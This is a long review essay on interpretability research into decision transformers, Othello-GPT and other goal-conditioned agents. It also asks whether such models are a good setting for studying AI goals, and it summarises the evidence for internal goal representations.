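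The tools and some of the people also came from language-model research. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes how researchers extended causal tracing, a method related to activation patching, from language models to models that also process images, and then to video. Bear Häon, who worked on *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, says a 2023 AI safety fellowship in Cambridge introduced him to mechanistic interpretability.

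*Not All Features Are Created Equal* used probes to find out where robot models go wrong. The probes could read grounding, the link between an instruction and what it refers to, with over 99% success, so the researchers concluded that the fault lay later, in the pathway that produces the action. This is plausible, but if the rest of the network can't use what the probes read, the problem begins earlier, with how the network represents the instruction.

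*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* studies the action pathway itself. Its researchers knew of no earlier study that had systematically traced how changing an instruction affects the computations inside these models. They applied activation patching to the action expert of π0.5 and the action decoder of GR00T N1.7, and also used attribution, which estimates how much each internal part contributed to an output.

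A study of five robot models by Grant and colleagues found that a common shortcut, averaging activations over all token positions, destroyed information that the robot's actions depended on, even though a network could reconstruct the averaged activations well. The same could easily happen in a decision transformer, whose sequence also mixes different kinds of token. An average over returns, states and actions might be easy to reconstruct without showing which state led to which action.

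These studies count against the idea that imitation itself puts interpretability researchers off. They fit the idea that researchers follow language models, but robot models also differ from decision transformers in being larger and controlling physical machines. The US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research supported Häon and his colleagues, which suggests that practical importance may matter as much as language. Two studies also examined VPT, which played Minecraft without a language model. A better test would compare the number of interpretability studies on robot models with and without a pretrained language model, matched for size and practical use.

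## The lack of a shared small model

Another, more practical explanation is the lack of a shared small model. Researchers can download GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and start work the same day with years of earlier results to build on. Those who want to study decision transformers may have to build one first. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom argued that well-understood toy models could speed up interpretability research and hoped MemoryDT would be the first of many. But neither he nor anyone else seems to have blamed the neglect on the lack of such models, so this explanation is an inference.

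### What makes a small model shared

A shared small model is a small public model that many researchers study, so that their results build on one another. A model is more likely to serve this purpose if its developers release the weights, the training data and some checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. It also helps if people can read the inputs, the behaviour is worth explaining and standard tools work on the model. It has succeeded if unconnected groups use it.

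| Criterion | GPT-2 small | Pythia | D4RL decision transformers | Bloom's models | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through his app | Yes |
| Training checkpoints | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public data | No | Yes, when released | Yes | Partly: code to regenerate it | Yes |
| Discrete, readable inputs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour worth explaining | Yes | Yes | Partly: walking, with little need for memory | Yes, though simple | Yes |
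| Compatible tools | Yes | Yes | Need adapting | Yes | Yes, after conversion |
| Interpretability work by unconnected groups | Yes | Yes | None found | None found | Yes |

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, with 154 training checkpoints for each model. OpenAI never released GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints or training data, although other groups have made substitutes. Interpretability researchers still use GPT-2 widely, so a model can evidently become a shared research subject without its developer releasing either.

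Bloom's models do surprisingly well in this comparison. They fall far behind Othello-GPT only in the last row, which records what researchers did with a model rather than the model's own properties. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers stayed away because they had nothing suitable to study.

### Building one from scratch

Bloom wrote in May 2023 that he had spent the previous four months working on a pipeline for training decision transformers on grid worlds.

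1. **Choose an environment.** It has to be simple enough to analyse but hard enough for something interesting to happen. Bloom's obstacle task needed no memory, so he had to find another task to study how a model uses its past.

2. **Train or obtain an agent.** For the obstacle task, Bloom used an algorithm he had implemented during the ARENA course. That agent responded only to the latest frame, which was no use for the memory task. He lost time trying to train a transformer as an online agent, without much expertise in doing so, and eventually used an existing recurrent network from BabyAI, a research platform for grid worlds.

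3. **Record good and bad behaviour.** Without failures in the log, a decision transformer can't learn what a low return looks like. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom says he would ideally have written code to sample agents of varying quality, but it was much quicker to save what the agent did during training. For MemoryDT he made a trained agent act more randomly, which had a side effect. The agent's training included a bonus for varied behaviour, so it had learned to throw in pointless actions, and the extra randomness put many more of them in the log. MemoryDT now gives such actions some probability when the requested return is 0.

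4. **Choose an encoding.** Bloom's first choice was the raw code numbers that made his obstacle model avoid walls for their colour.

5. **Train the sequence model.** Bloom tried zero to two layers, three widths, two or four heads and contexts of one, three or nine time steps. He tested the candidates by running them in the environment with a high requested return, and then had to check that the chosen model also responded to low ones.

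6. **Adapt the tools.** He rewrote the original decision transformer code to work with TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a transformer's activations. He also built an app in which a person plays the game while watching the model's activations and preferred actions. MemoryDT follows such a fixed routine that he considered this essential, because a user can push it off course and see what it would do next.

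Somebody who studies GPT-2 small can skip all six steps. But the next person to study a decision transformer would need less than four months, because Bloom built and published general tools. The documentation for his software gives one command for training an agent and another for training a decision transformer on the agent's recordings. The software was still rough, and Bloom admits in the documentation that he hadn't been too careful about the installation instructions. His list of next steps included language instructions and causal scrubbing, a stricter way of testing whether a proposed circuit explains a behaviour.

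### Joint angles and board squares

Hugging Face hosts pretrained decision transformers for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but their inputs and outputs are hard to interpret. Hopper's state is a list of 11 numbers for the robot's height, angles and speeds, and its action is three torques.

In MemoryDT, a researcher can swap a key for a ball and know in advance that the turn should reverse. But if Hopper's knee angle changes from 0.31 to 0.35 radians, it isn't obvious what the torques should be, and the robot may never reach the new combination of angles and speeds. Patching a grid-world model either changes the turn or doesn't, but nearly any patch to a Hopper model will change the three torques slightly, so the researcher also has to decide how much change counts as different behaviour.

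The Trajectory Transformer divides each number into bins, which produces discrete tokens, but the 47th bin of a knee angle isn't a concept in the way that a key is. It might be better to probe for facts computed from the numbers, such as whether the foot is on the ground or the robot is about to fall. Somebody would first have to choose those facts and write code to compute them.

There may also be less to discover in a Hopper model, because it has no hidden state to infer. Othello-GPT's input does not include the board, so the interesting question was whether the model had reconstructed it.

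### The original Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a move can change squares far from where the new disc is placed.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to investigate a dispute over whether language models only memorise statistical patterns in text or represent the process behind it. The researchers trained an eight-layer GPT-style network to predict the next move from the moves so far, without giving it the rules. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that start out occupied.

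The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Such data is far easier to produce than a decision transformer's, because a short program can generate it without an agent, rewards or a mixture of skill levels. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

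Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, but on an untrained network they did little better than linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

To test whether the network used this information, they changed its activations until the probe reported a board with one square altered:

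$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector, $p_\theta$ is the probe, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on $B'$ and counted missing and wrongly included moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

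### The linear correction

Nanda suspected that such powerful techniques were obscuring a simpler representation. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how he found it. The network represents the board linearly, but it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white.

A little arithmetic shows why this defeated the linear probes. Let $b_t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is, and let $m_t$ be $+1$ if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, with black as $+1$, is

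$$c_t = b_t\, m_t.$$

If a black disc stays in place for four turns, $m_t$ goes $+1, -1, +1, -1$ while the colour remains $+1$. A linear probe can read $m_t$ and $b_t$ separately but can't multiply them, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can. Nanda thinks the original probes learned to do this multiplication.

Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original paper, expected a truly non-linear one. Wattenberg then joined the follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). In that paper, linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". Simply adding a probe's direction to the activations changed a disc's owner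 as effectively as the original method, averaging 0.10 errors compared with the original's 0.12.

The board representation does not fully explain the network's moves, though. Late in the game, the network's predictions of legal moves are often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards, although changing the board representation still changes its late moves.

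Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours. He credits Li's team with making the project possible by releasing the weights, data and code. Bloom's work took four months. The comparison is unfair to Bloom, since Nanda was an experienced researcher and wasn't building a pipeline, but it does show how quickly a second group can get results once another has built and released what it needs.

### Follow-up work to 2026

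Later studies disagree about how orderly the network's representation of the game is. Jennifer Lin and others argued in 2024 that it had learned "a bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe one mechanism that Lin's team found, in which a neuron fires after a trapping move and helps to update the colours of the trapped discs. They also cite work by Vafa and others showing that a version trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games does not do this.

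Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that the models learned similar board features, and took this as much stronger evidence that such models reconstruct the board. (Zhang's thesis cites the paper as support for local heuristics, which is the opposite of its stated conclusion.)

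Other researchers use the network to test methods, because a short program can check whether a method has found the right board. Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a small decision tree to each neuron to describe when it fires. According to Zhang, these trees describe nearly half of the neurons in layer 5 fairly well. The work came out of a research programme, Algoverse, so the model is also useful to people who need a manageable project.

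Two recent papers reuse the original weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much of the probes' success simpler information could explain. Its toughest comparison uses the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. It concludes that the case for a world model is strongest when the probes use Nanda's "mine" and "yours" labels.

Cao and colleagues look for signs of illegal moves in the activations. They measure how far the activation vector $z_t$ moves from one turn to the next,

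$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert,$$

and compare the steps before and after each move. A score built from this ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of eight types of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. They also found that the total probability on illegal moves reaches 7.1% late in the game. That doesn't contradict the original error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the network's top choice.

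Some of the follow-up work shares only the task. Yuan and Søgaard trained their own models, and Zhang used a smaller board. Researchers can build on each other's results most directly when they study the same weights, but a common task still lets them ask whether different networks learn the same thing.

### Why Othello-GPT caught on

A model can become shared without processing language or having a commercial use, as Othello-GPT did. But its fame depended heavily on its relevance to language models, which gave people a reason to care about the result even if they didn't care about Othello. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses how the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng used the result to support the claim that "LLMs build world models".

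The original paper also claimed that the model's representation was non-linear, which others could test and overturn. Nanda wrote that a truly non-linear representation would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability, so he had a strong reason to check. He also published a list of starter projects on the model, because he considered it clean enough to be tractable but complex enough for researchers to learn something from it about transformers generally.

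Bloom also offered code and projects for others, but his MemoryDT post made no striking claim for sceptics to dispute. The lack of such a claim probably mattered more than the difference in setup effort, although nobody has tested this.

### Cause or effect

Availability influences what people study. *Interpretability in Action* chose VPT partly because it was one of the largest and most capable open-source agents acting in a 3D world. More advanced agents, such as SIMA, existed but weren't openly available. Before 2023, the lack of a readable, public decision transformer could have similarly discouraged researchers.

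The lack of a shared small model explains less of the neglect after Bloom released MemoryDT. The searches found only one later study of that model, by Bloom and Bailey, and so no sign that the release attracted an unconnected group. The searches also found no study that set out to explain the public D4RL checkpoints, though their continuous inputs are a good reason to avoid them.

A more recent example is *Decision Transformer Pocket*, a model on Hugging Face with 18,371 parameters. It acts in a corridor with a small reward nearby and a larger one behind a locked door. According to its developer, it went for the requested reward in all 600 test episodes. A behaviour-cloning model succeeded 33.3% of the time with the low target and 66.7% with the high one, as we would expect if it ignored the target and always did the same thing from each of the three starting positions. This looks like an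 easy first project for an interpretability researcher, but the searches found no follow-up. Hugging Face doesn't track the model's downloads, so it's possible that few people know it exists.

If the lack of a shared model were the main obstacle, we might expect interested groups to train their own and publish results that are hard to combine. This happened with related models. For example, *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) trained a navigation model that received only the initial layout, an instruction and the actions, and found that probes could reconstruct later layouts reasonably well. The few dedicated studies of decision transformers, all involving Bloom, suggest low interest more than scattered effort, although the work of setting up a model could also have stopped people before they had anything to publish.

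Accounts of abandoned projects would help show whether the lack of a shared small model contributed to the neglect. It did if people tried to study decision transformers and gave up because of the agents, recordings or tools they needed. The one case on record, Levoso's, suggests otherwise, since he already had a working model when he turned to algorithm distillation.

Developers could test this explanation directly by releasing a well-documented decision transformer with checkpoints, recordings and TransformerLens support, then seeing whether unconnected groups publish on it within two years. Such groups published on Othello-GPT within one year. To separate convenience from publicity, the developers could run a programme in which newcomers choose between the two models, with equally good tutorials for both. If many chose the decision transformer, the difficulty of setup would explain much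 of the neglect. If they still preferred Othello-GPT, better tools alone would probably change little.

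## Are these models a clean setting for studying goals?

A well-documented decision transformer would be worth building only if researchers could learn something from it that they couldn't learn as easily elsewhere. Bloom thought they could learn about goals. Alignment researchers want to know what an AI system is trying to bring about, since a system with the wrong goal may behave well until its circumstances change. A decision transformer receives the desired outcome as a number, but that number may not reveal the model's goal, because a network can respond to it without pursuing the outcome it represents.

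### Bloom's case for agent simulators

Bloom writes in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* that he isn't sure how to measure an AI's goals, but thinks it's reasonable to start by studying how a model imitates agents whose goals people already understand.

Grid-world tasks help because their success conditions are known. In MemoryDT's task, the agent succeeds if it reaches the matching object. To do so, it must make a series of choices that fit together, each from a separate pass through the network. Bloom expects it to be much easier to understand how single predictions relate to consistent pursuit of a goal when the task is getting a key to unlock a door than when it is getting ChatGPT to start a crypto business.

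The network is also a small transformer. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda speculates, with low confidence, that small transformers may be the easiest networks to interpret in reinforcement learning because attention makes the flow of information easier to observe. The requested return also gives researchers a convenient control.

Bloom also says that agent simulators resemble the systems people want to align in that they take several kinds of input, allow fine-tuning after initial training, and need users to steer them. He counts their small size and narrow range of outputs as advantages.

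Finally, he argues that one model simulates several agents, but this is only partly true of MemoryDT. Its log contains two versions of the agent, one more random than the other. They differ in how reliably they reach the matching object, but they have the same goal.

MemoryDT heads for the wrong object when the requested return is 0, although no agent in the log was trying to lose. The more random version sometimes went the wrong way by accident, and requesting 0 selects the behaviour seen in those episodes. Someone who saw only MemoryDT's actions might conclude that it wanted to fail.

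A log from agents with different goals would suit Bloom's purpose better. For example, one agent could go to the matching object, and another could go to the key regardless of the instruction. Researchers could then check whether the network represents the two goals separately.

### Copying a trained agent

Nanda's *200 COP in MI* gives another reason to study imitators. Problem 8.19 is to train a network to copy the output logits of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, reverse-engineer the copy, and then look for the same circuits in the original. Nanda guesses that reinforcement learning leaves "vestigial organs" in a network, circuits that were useful early in training but are now obsolete. The copy may lack them because it learns only from the finished agent, and it can also be smaller.

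A decision transformer is a similar kind of copy, but it learns from the actions an agent took, which carry less information than the logits about the agent's other options. It also has to learn how actions vary with the return. Bloom's obstacle model was trained on the log of an agent that was still learning, so its data included the early behaviour that Nanda hoped to exclude.

Training a model to copy an agent can only remove leftovers that no longer affect the agent's behaviour. Those that still affect it are copied too, which is how MemoryDT inherited the original agent's pointless actions. Bloom planned to compare the preferences of MemoryDT and the original agent. Comparing their circuits as well would test Nanda's guess.

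The copy might be cleaner to study but less useful for studying goals. Even if the original agent chooses actions by estimating how good their outcomes would be, a copy could reproduce its choices without making any such estimate.

### What a requested return does

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A dataset contains 200 one-step episodes, 100 with each action, and the gamble succeeds in exactly 10 of its 100 episodes.

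| Action | Episodes paying 10 | Episodes paying 5 | Episodes paying 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Every episode that earned 10 was a gamble, so a decision transformer that fits this log perfectly will always gamble when the user requests 10:

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

But the gamble earns only $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ on average. A value-based method would compare the averages, 5 and 1, and choose the safe action. Requesting a return of 5 would also work, but the user would have to know to request 5. Filtered cloning makes the same mistake if the filter is strict, because the best 5% of episodes are all gambles. A looser filter that keeps the best 55% would keep 100 safe choices and 10 gambles.

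A request for 0 also produces the gamble, because every episode that earned 0 was a gamble. The highest and lowest requests therefore lead to the same behaviour. The model could still be aiming for exactly the number requested, since gambling is the only way to get either 10 or 0.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that counts against this reply. To put numbers on it, suppose a good button wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the recorded players pressed the bad button nine times out of ten. In 1,000 presses, the good button wins 90 times out of 100 and the bad one 90 times out of 900. Each button accounts for half of the wins, so a model asked for a win presses each half the time. It wins 50% of its games, while pressing only the good button would win 90%.

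The model is therefore not maximising its chance of getting the requested return. With unlimited data, it learns

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $g$ is the requested return and $\beta$ is the recorded behaviour. It starts from what the recorded agents usually did and shifts towards actions that often preceded that return. If those agents rarely chose the best action, the shift may not be enough.

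### When requesting a high return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also worked out when this method finds the best policy. Besides unlimited data and a network that can fit it, their guarantee needs four conditions:

1. The same action in the same state always has the same result, although the starting state may vary.
2. From every starting state, the log includes some trajectories with the requested return.
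3. The requested return is the best one achievable from that starting state.
4. The program subtracts each reward from the request as the episode goes on, as it does for a decision transformer.

If the environment is only nearly deterministic, they can still limit how far the average return $J$ falls below the request $f(s_1)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2.$$

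Here $\epsilon$ is the largest probability of an unusual result, $\alpha_f$ is the smallest probability, across starting states, of the requested return in the log, and $H$ is the number of steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the gamble's 10 is rescaled to 1. For the gamble, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\alpha_f$ is 0.05 and $H$ is 1, so the limit is $0.1 \times (20 + 2) = 2.2$. The actual shortfall is 0.9, and it can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

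Good trajectories can also be too rare to learn from, even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks on a plane, with a reward of 1 for each step in a central region and −1 for each step in the ring around it. A walk that reached the centre usually spent longer in the ring than in the centre, so few if any recorded walks had a positive return. Neither the decision transformer nor the two-layer network from *RvS* achieved a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the centre, return-conditioned methods did well, though IQL did better.

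Bloom's obstacle task violates the first condition because the obstacles move at random. MemoryDT's task is much closer to the ideal because only the starting arrangement varies and the log contains many successes. Requesting a high return is therefore a reasonable way to condition MemoryDT on success, but this depends on the task, so it wouldn't hold for decision transformers in general.

### Combining parts of different trajectories

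Chen and colleagues' shortest-path model combined some recorded segments in new ways. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioning doesn't do this in general, even with unlimited data. Suppose some recorded trips start at A, and half of these pass through a junction, where they all turn away from the goal. Other trips start at B, pass through the same junction and continue to the goal, which earns a reward of 1.

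The log contains every step needed to get from A to the goal. But no logged trip from A earned 1, so a request for 1 at A matches nothing the model was trained on. A request for 0 leads to the junction half the time, and there the model turns away from the goal because the request is still 0.

The decision transformer's memory makes this worse. Even if the user raises the request to 1 at the junction, the model has a record of starting at A, and no trip from A reached the goal. In a simulated version of the problem, the memoryless network from *RvS* did almost as well as value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. Both failed on a harder version that added trips leading the wrong way from the start.

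Bloom values these models because they can continue the behaviour of a particular agent, but that ability is the problem here. The decision transformer continues the trip as travellers from A did. A system trying to reach the goal would take the turn that leads there, wherever it had come from.

### Incoherence and retraining

Return-conditioning can also go wrong when a model doesn't take its own later choices into account. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) illustrates this with a mountain race. A runner can take a ridge path or a forest path, and each forks later. On the ridge, one branch always leads to success and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, either branch leads to success with probability 0.75.

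Runners who choose at random succeed half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest. A model trained on these runners and asked for success therefore takes the ridge with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.75} = 40\%.$$

But if this model took the ridge, it would always choose the right branch at the fork, because no recorded runner succeeded on the other one, so it would succeed every time. Yet it makes the first choice as if a random runner would take over afterwards.

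Karwowski and Douglas study what happens when a model learns from its own actions. The model runs many races, a new model trains on all of them, including the failures, and the user again requests success. Working through the race example gives these results:

| Rounds of retraining | Chance of taking the ridge | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 85% |
| 1 | 47% | 87% |
| 2 | 54% | 89% |
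| 9 | 90% | 97% |

More recordings of the random runners would not have this effect, because the first model already predicts them perfectly.

Karwowski and Douglas define the incoherence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^{Q}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The policy $\pi^{Q}$ favours actions that would turn out better if $\pi$ made all the later choices. KL divergence measures how much the two policies differ, and is zero when they agree. Retraining provably never lowers the return. If the original policy gives every action nonzero probability in every state, repeated retraining also converges on an optimal policy, and incoherence disappears in the limit.

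The paper tests this on 140 small, randomly generated problems with four rounds of retraining. Within each problem, return rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98. The paper leaves tests on decision transformers to future work.

The race result is consistent with the guarantee from Brandfonbrener and colleagues because the forest path succeeds only some of the time, which breaks their first condition. If the forest earned a fixed 0.75 and the user requested 1, the model would take the ridge immediately. Retraining doesn't fix the gamble, because if success means earning 10, the gamble is the best way to achieve it. The problem is what the user asked for.

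An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), did include a decision transformer. The researchers trained it on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then requested a win and had it play an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The model averaged 0.71 when it went first, and two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83.

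This improvement fits the theory but doesn't confirm that incoherence was the problem. Their measure of incoherence for the first player fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, although they point out that the theory guarantees a fall only in the limit. The model could also have improved by learning how a random opponent plays. Its original data included every possible game once, so the games weren't weighted by how often they occur against such an opponent.

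The best reason to study goals in these models could be that researchers can retrain them. They could compare a decision transformer's internals before and after it learns from its own actions, looking for changes that appear as it starts to take its later choices into account. Karwowski and Douglas suggest training on a game such as chess, where researchers can control the data. Bloom also listed fine-tuning agent simulators among the projects he wanted help with.

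### Where a goal could come from

The requested return is the user's goal, supplied to the model as input. Changing this number can immediately change the model's behaviour. Written instructions to robot models work the same way.

A model can also infer a goal from history, as Kobayashi and colleagues' sequence models did when they inferred the recorded agent's destination. MemoryDT may similarly infer which version of the agent it is simulating. Bloom reports that pushing MemoryDT off its usual route seems to make it start simulating the more random version.

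This kind of inference goes wrong when the history contains the model's own guesses. Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of the last five changed every time, and only the experts knew it. The model learned that the lock opens after someone flips the last five switches, so it expected success even when it had flipped them at random. After it trained on its own attempts, its error in predicting whether the lock would open fell from a KL divergence of 1.39 to 0.18.

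Goals that persist when the request, history and surroundings change are closest to what worries alignment researchers, who want to know whether a system might pursue something nobody asked for. Nothing in a decision transformer's training favours such goals, because the model lowers its loss by adapting its behaviour to the context. Decision transformers are therefore useful for studying how a network picks up a goal from its context, but poorly suited to studying persistent goals, unless retraining turns out to create them.

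### Testing MemoryDT for a goal representation

Three tests help show whether part of a network represents a goal. Researchers should be able to read the goal from that part, changing the goal there should redirect the model's behaviour, and the redirection should still work in new layouts. The last test matters because a change that works in only one corridor may have altered a memorised turn instead of a goal.

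MemoryDT has two candidates. One is the instruction feature, which passes the first two tests because Bloom and Bailey could read it out and could shift the model's preferred turn by changing it.

They did not test it in new layouts, since their decoys left the corridor and the two possible target positions unchanged. Testing a new layout would be difficult because of how MemoryDT encodes its observations. If no key ever appeared in a certain square during training, the network would not have learned to use the vector for a key there. A failure could then come from this encoding, so it would be weak evidence about goals. Bloom would need a log with many different layouts.

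The other candidate is the requested return. It is easy to read from the input, and changing it sends the model to the other object. It is less clear where the network combines the return with the instruction, because Bloom's patching results were puzzling. As future work, he planned to make the model perform well whatever the requested return, or respond to the return only when the instruction was a key. Success would be stronger evidence of an internal goal representation than the effect of changing the input.

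### The maze-solving agent

Researchers had already gone further with an online agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters, according to an earlier forum post of the same title.

The researchers identified 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. A channel is a grid of activations, each corresponding to a region of the maze. By editing the activations for a chosen location, they could often make the mouse go there without retraining the network. They measured success by how probable the edited network made the path to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 across all squares when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked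 better than either edit, so they concluded that the network also tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

This agent comes closer than MemoryDT to passing the third test, because the edits work in many mazes, though not equally well everywhere. According to a post announcing the paper, squares farther from the path to the top-right corner were harder targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later found that an agent with several targets didn't use a specialised channel for each. The specialised cheese channels may therefore not be typical even of maze-solving agents.

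One commenter objected that channel 55 might encode only where the cheese is, not the goal of reaching it. Editing the channel could then redirect the mouse without changing its goal. The edits fit either interpretation. Turner, who worked on the paper, found a vector that drew the mouse to the top-right corner in a range of mazes when he added it to the activations. That looks more like a change of goal, since the mouse was drawn to a location instead of the cheese, but the vector could also have made the network act as if the cheese were there.

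A decision transformer has an advantage over the maze agent for studying goals because researchers can change its requested return while keeping everything else fixed. The maze agent has no such input. When researchers change MemoryDT's requested return, it heads for a different object even though its observations still show the same objects in the same places. A change in how the model represents the objects' locations is therefore a much less likely explanation. Researchers could trace the difference through the network to find where information about the world is combined with information about what to do with it.

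### A language model in a grid world

Researchers can now run the same kind of experiment on language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers. They gave it a text map of a Minigrid maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

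On the smallest grids, 7 by 7, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key 17% of the time. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A language model has such associations from its earlier training, so its goal is harder to identify than that of a network trained on only one task.

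They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. Probes with a hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, while linear probes identified at most 39%. The reconstructions were imprecise, but even on the largest grids the probes placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Since the prompt contains the whole maze, this shows only that the model retains some of its input, not that it has the aim of reaching the goal.

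Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate, so they attribute many of its mistakes to a faulty picture of the maze. Some of this agreement must be chance, because there are only four directions and more than one may be optimal. Maps decoded from unrelated mazes would provide a baseline for chance agreement. The true maze also accounted for more of the model's moves than the decoded map did (87% versus 83%, averaged across grid sizes).

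Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activations before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The maps became less accurate after reasoning, which may mean that the model had moved on from representing the maze to choosing an action.

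The evidence that the model uses these representations is weak. When the researchers moved the goal or the agent in one run and patched the activations into another, the model's actions changed only if they patched every layer at once. Patching a single layer where the probes had worked had no effect on the actions. Arghal and colleagues call establishing a causal link an open challenge.

| System | Reading out the goal | Redirecting behaviour | New layouts |
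|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryDT's instruction feature | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Kobayashi and colleagues' sequence models | Yes | Yes, with matrices trained for each subgoal | New orders of subgoals |
| Maze-solving agent | Yes, from 11 channels | Often | Many mazes, but weaker for some squares |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Approximately | Only by patching all layers at once | The probes work on several grid sizes, but redirection isn't established |

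The maze agent has the best results on these tests, although it wasn't trained to predict recorded behaviour. Kobayashi and colleagues' models have the next best results, and they received no returns. Researchers can therefore find something like a goal representation without requested returns. Requested returns are most useful for separating what a network represents about its surroundings from what it does with that information.

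### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively. A mouse running towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry, and each goal would produce the same run. It might also be looking for something yellow, in which case its goal is cheese only because of what its surroundings contain. Different systems could also represent the same goal in completely different ways. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such measures can be useful, but would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

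They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking for goals in activations, because the classifiers weren't given any. Raw weights are also hard to compare, since networks can often perform the same computation with their units in a different order. In addition, the networks only classified data points and never had to act.

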